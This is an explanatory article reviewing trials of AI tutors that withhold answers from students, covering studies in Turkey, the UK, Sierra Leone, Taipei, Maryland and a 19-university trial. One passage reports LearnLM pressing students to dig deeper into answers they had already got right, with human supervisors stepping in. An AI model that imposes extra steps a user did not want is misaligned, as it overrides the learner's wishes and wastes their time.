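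TutorRL and Eduardo have also been limited to mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and a model can easily write a similar problem with new numbers. Both would be much harder for a history essay. Neither team tested its tutors on real students, so all the gains they report were made by Llama acting as the student.

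## Whether tutors that withhold answers help students learn

Only trials with real students can show whether people learn from tutors that withhold answers. Records of ordinary use, such as StudyChat, can't settle the question. In StudyChat, the level of help barely predicted exam results, but nearly every student got a lot of help.

A good experiment would give two groups of students the same model with the same information, let it reveal answers to only one group, and test everyone without help some weeks later. Most trials instead compare a tutor that withholds answers with a textbook, a written hint or an ordinary lesson. If the tutor's students do better, withholding answers is only one of several possible reasons.

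### Practising with GPT-4 in a Turkish high school

The study closest to that design is *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which tested two GPT-4 tutors on nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 in autumn 2023. A journal published it in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

Each class had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they immediately took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem needed the same ideas as one of the practice problems, so the exam tested near transfer. The researchers assigned each class to practise with only their books and notes, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT (GPT Base), or with a version that had safeguards (GPT Tutor).

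The table adds each tutor's estimated effect to the average score of the group without AI.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged (95% confidence interval: about −3 to +2 percentage points). Its safeguards therefore prevented the loss, but students learned only about as much as they would have from their books.

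Students who used GPT Base did worse on the exam but didn't think they had, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better. A survey asking students whether their tutor helped them would therefore have made both tutors look more helpful than they were.

### What the guarded version was given

Both prompts told GPT-4 to tutor the student and included the problem. GPT Base's prompt also told it to follow the student's instructions carefully, which makes it hard to refuse a request for the answer. GPT Tutor's prompt added three things:

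- It had rules about withholding. The tutor was never to give the full solution, and it was to ask for the student's work before helping. It started with as little information as possible, though a later hint could include the next step.
- It contained one or more correct solutions, written by the school's teachers.
- It listed common mistakes and how to respond to them.

In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Tutor's prompt contained the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and four steps for reaching it. It also included a suggestion to start with what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines, and a warning that some students would take the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3.

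The solutions made a big difference because GPT-4 was unreliable on these problems. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when asked "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. Students who used it might therefore have done badly on the exam because they copied answers without thinking, or because they learned wrong methods.

Bastani and colleagues favour the first explanation. When GPT Base tended to make logical errors on a practice problem, its students did worse on that problem, but not measurably worse on the matching exam problem. If they had studied the faulty reasoning, they should have done worse on the exam problem too. The messages students sent also support this explanation. Students with GPT Base most often just asked for the answer, while students with GPT Tutor sent more messages and increasingly asked for help or offered their own attempts.

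This is good evidence that students copied answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of withholding them. On practice problems that GPT Base always got right, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 points, though the true loss could be zero. A third tutor, with the teachers' solutions and permission to reveal them, would have separated the effect of withholding answers from the effect of making fewer mistakes. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so students who copy from an ordinary chatbot now get more correct answers, and the 2023 figures may not apply to them.

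*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) also found this broader pattern in randomised trials with 1,222 people. AI help improved their immediate performance, but they persisted less and did worse once they no longer had it.

### A Socratic tutor in British classrooms

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a classroom trial of LearnLM on Eedi, a maths platform for schools. The trial lasted seven weeks and involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. When a student got the first question of a short unit wrong, the platform offered help, which was a written hint about the likely misconception for 91 students and a chat for the other 74. In each chat session, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them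 for a human tutor to approve, edit or replace.

LearnLM's prompt included instructions to ask Socratic questions and not reveal the answer. Like GPT Tutor, it also had information that an ordinary chatbot would lack, including an explanation of the misconception behind the student's wrong answer.

| Students who answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
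| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question in the unit after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row shows the best test of learning, because the next unit covers a new topic that builds on the previous one. LearnLM leads human tutors there by 5.5 points, but the 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true difference) runs from −1.4 to 12.4. Its 10-point lead over written hints is much more certain.

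None of the three groups was simply given the answer. The written hints were also meant to make students think about their mistake, so the trial compared different ways of withholding the answer. The results favoured a conversation over a fixed hint, but they don't show what would have happened if LearnLM had explained more.

Human supervisors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's drafts. The most common reason, which applied to roughly one draft in nine, was to adjust the pace before a student became exasperated. One supervisor described LearnLM asking students to dig deeper into an answer they had already got right when they wanted to move on. The best results in this trial therefore came from a model that kept asking questions, supervised by a person who could stop it.

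Eedi cautions that the study isn't definitive proof, and has since started a second trial with Google DeepMind. Eedi's *Launched* describes the new trial as a 12-week study of 1,525 students at ten schools.

### Chatbots that fit the curriculum

Other trials suggest that the material a chatbot draws on can affect students as much as its teaching style. In *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025) randomly offered different chatbots to 2,440 secondary students. A chatbot tailored to the curriculum raised the share of students who completed a module by 9.7 percentage points, while a generic one lowered it by 5.0.

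Offering students the tailored chatbot also raised their immediate test scores by 0.06 standard deviations (SD). A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and researchers use it to compare results from different tests. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.06 SD moves an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and a gain of 0.26 SD moves them to about the 60th.

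A tutor may not need to converse to help students learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) tested written help with 274 people working on algebra or statistics. Those who got help written by ChatGPT learned significantly more than those who got none, and did not differ significantly in learning from those who got help written by human tutors.

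### Lessons built around the tutor

Google tested Gemini's Guided Learning in ordinary maths lessons in Sierra Leone. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, reports that 1,763 junior secondary students at 12 schools took part for eight weeks. According to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 48 classrooms either to use Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons or to continue as usual. Among the 1,423 students included in the analysis, those in the Guided Learning classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a final test without AI.

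Guided Learning asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in only 2%. Over the eight weeks, the share of queries in which students sought solutions fell from 25% to 10%. This is encouraging because students in other deployments rarely took up guidance, and it shows that a tutor can withhold answers in a real classroom without students giving up on it.

But the comparison classes had no AI tutor at all, so we can't tell from them whether withholding answers helped. Teachers also designed the lessons around Gemini, set the goals, led discussions and moved around the room while students worked in pairs. Some said that preparing lessons with Gemini had taught them new ways to explain fractions. Any of this could have raised scores, even if the tutor had given away more answers. Students who started with stronger maths skills gained the most, which is a concern if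 the tutor is meant for those who are struggling.

Adak and colleagues count a Harvard physics trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025), *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, among the controlled studies in which well-structured AI tutoring improved learning. The comparison was demanding, because students in active learning work on problems in class instead of only listening. But this trial, too, doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers, because a carefully designed AI lesson differs from a class in many other ways.

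In the largest of these trials, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors design the AI however they thought would help. The researchers recruited 55 classes with 7,200 students, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis, and randomly assigned each class to introduce AI immediately or wait a term. They then compared how much exam scores had changed from earlier years in the two groups. Nearly all the exams were on paper, in person and supervised.

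Exam scores rose by an estimated 0.26 standard deviations if each class counts equally, or 0.32 if each student does. The 95% confidence interval for the first estimate runs from 0.02 to 0.51, so the true effect could be tiny or very large.

Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer, and 19 classes had coaching agents that used Socratic questions. But the average class used AI for three teaching purposes, and the other purposes included role-play, simulations and help finding course materials. Li and colleagues say the trial is too small to separate the effects of these uses. When students described what they valued most, 49% mentioned practice and exam preparation, and only 2% mentioned support for critical thinking, such as getting hints instead of answers. One instructor rewrote the prompt several times to make the tutor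 withhold answers, but it still revealed details and answered the questions meant for discussion.

Li and colleagues attribute their success to letting instructors design the AI, because earlier trials with centrally designed tools had worse results. Their trial can't confirm this, since no class received a centrally designed tutor.

### The same tutor with different practice problems

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month trial in 2025 that taught Python to students at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students used the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until a student had made a substantial effort. Only the order of the practice problems differed, and the trial shows how much that can matter.

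Half of the students got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, a separate program estimated what each student knew and how fast they were learning, then chose the difficulty of the next problem. The program used the number of serious attempts a student needed and the quality of their chat with the tutor. For instance, a student who only asked for the answer showed less sign of understanding than one who asked what a line of code did.

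Students with personalised sequences scored 0.15 SD higher than the other group on a final exam taken on paper. Complete beginners and near-beginners gained 0.22 SD, while those who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. Most of the others dropped out or were flagged for cheating by the researchers, but the two groups lost similar numbers.

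Both groups completed about the same number of problems, so extra exercises can't explain the result. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) reports that the personalised group spent about three minutes longer on each problem. Chung and colleagues estimate that extra time and extra attempts account for nearly all of the gain. This is plausible but not certain, because they randomised the problem sequence, not students' effort. More motivated students may work longer and also learn more for other reasons.

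The personalised group also had better conversations with the chatbot, asking for more explanations and fewer answers. A student may demand the answer because the problem is too hard, and an easier problem could then help more than a firmer refusal. Both groups had a tutor that withheld answers, so the trial is evidence for choosing suitable problems but did not test whether withholding answers helped.

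### Getting students to use a tutor

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on two studies by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland. The study with the more encouraging results followed 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, during the 2025–26 school year. Teachers could assign them problems on Goblins, a maths website where an AI tutor gives step-by-step help by text, speech or drawing on a virtual whiteboard.

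Students who solved at least two problems a week on Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. This wasn't a randomised trial, so the frequent users may have been keener on maths. The more reliable finding is that half of the students solved that many problems, whereas usually only about 5% of students use educational software as recommended. But two problems a week is a modest target, and only 6% of students spent half an hour a week on Goblins.

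Giving students an AI tutor doesn't guarantee that they will use it or learn from it. Adak and colleagues describe an AI tutor, Ruffle&Riley, that engaged students more but gave them no significant short-term advantage over reading. They also cite a study in which long-term access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, didn't automatically lead to real tutoring conversations.

Reports of these trials often convert their results into extra months or years of schooling, but they use very different rates. Chung and colleagues equate 0.15 SD with six to nine months, and Ghahramani equates 0.26 SD with 1.2 to 1.7 years. The organisation that commissioned the Goblins study equates 0.11 SD with three months. At Ghahramani's rate, the Goblins difference would equal at least half a year. Comparing the standard deviations is safer, although equal gains on different tests may not mean the same thing.

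### Falling grades at the University of Maryland

Liu's other study, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues), seems to show an AI tutor doing serious harm. In autumn 2025, the study randomly assigned 30 instructors, with 2,379 students between them, to teach with or without an AI assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructors had selected.

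Among sections of the same course, students with access got final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it, and their recorded participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, was 0.90 SD lower. Across all courses, the drop in grades was 0.29 SD, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The estimated grade losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to college as for other students.

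The assistant gave direct instruction by default, so this study didn't test a tutor that withholds answers. The assistant also had a tutoring mode that guided students towards a response, but only two instructors had it on at the end of term. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback on their own work. Liu and colleagues say their findings don't establish what more scaffolded tutoring would do.

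The study may also have been a weak test of the assistant. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026), an education professor, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had just one session. Most courses had almost no use. He considers large losses implausible when so few students used the tool.

A rough calculation supports him. If the assistant harmed only the 15% of students who used it, each user would have to lose about 2.5 SD (0.37/0.15) to produce an average loss of 0.37 SD across the class. That would take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. For participation, each user would have to drop by 6 SD, which is practically impossible.

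The assistant could have affected students who never opened it if instructors changed their courses because of it, for example by setting fewer online activities. Chance differences between instructors could also explain the result. Random assignment balances large groups well, but with about 15 instructors on each side, a few strict graders or a few who rarely set quizzes could make a big difference. Final grades also depend on each instructor's marking and may include homework, so they measure learning less directly than the supervised exams in the 19-university trial.

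Students in the comparison sections could presumably also use ChatGPT or other chatbots on their own. If so, the study compared students who had both an official assistant and ordinary chatbots with students who had only ordinary chatbots. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university is still holding off on a wider release. That is sensible, but mostly because so few students wanted to use the assistant. The study is weak evidence that the assistant lowered anyone's grades.

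### How little is known about lasting learning

Few studies of AI tutors measure whether students learn, and hardly any check whether the learning lasts. Adak and colleagues sorted the 88 studies they reviewed by the strongest claim about learners each could support. Seventy-six at least assessed the quality of the teaching, but only ten measured learning by real students. Just one met their strict standard for transfer to new material or retention after a delay. Many of the 88 had other aims, such as building a better simulated student, so the low numbers don't mean the rest failed. The search ended in August 2026, before the Maryland and 19-university results came out.

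A Stanford review of research on AI in schools found a similar shortage. The newsletter article *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026) reports that only 20 of the review's 800 studies had results that show cause and effect. Among those results, students who prepared for exams with general-purpose chatbots did worse on closed-book tests than students who used textbooks. That matches the result for GPT Base and may come from the same experiment.

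The timing of a test matters because a student can do well straight after practice and forget the method within weeks. Adak and colleagues cite research in which immediate success didn't reliably predict lasting learning. The Turkish exam came minutes after practice, and the British students usually went straight on to the next unit. The exams in Taipei and at the 19 universities covered months of work, so they are better evidence of lasting learning, but those trials didn't vary how much the tutor withheld.

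Pisan's planned trial would fill part of this gap because it includes a delayed test and a comparison tutor that can explain full solutions. If the two systems are otherwise the same, any difference in scores should come from withholding answers.
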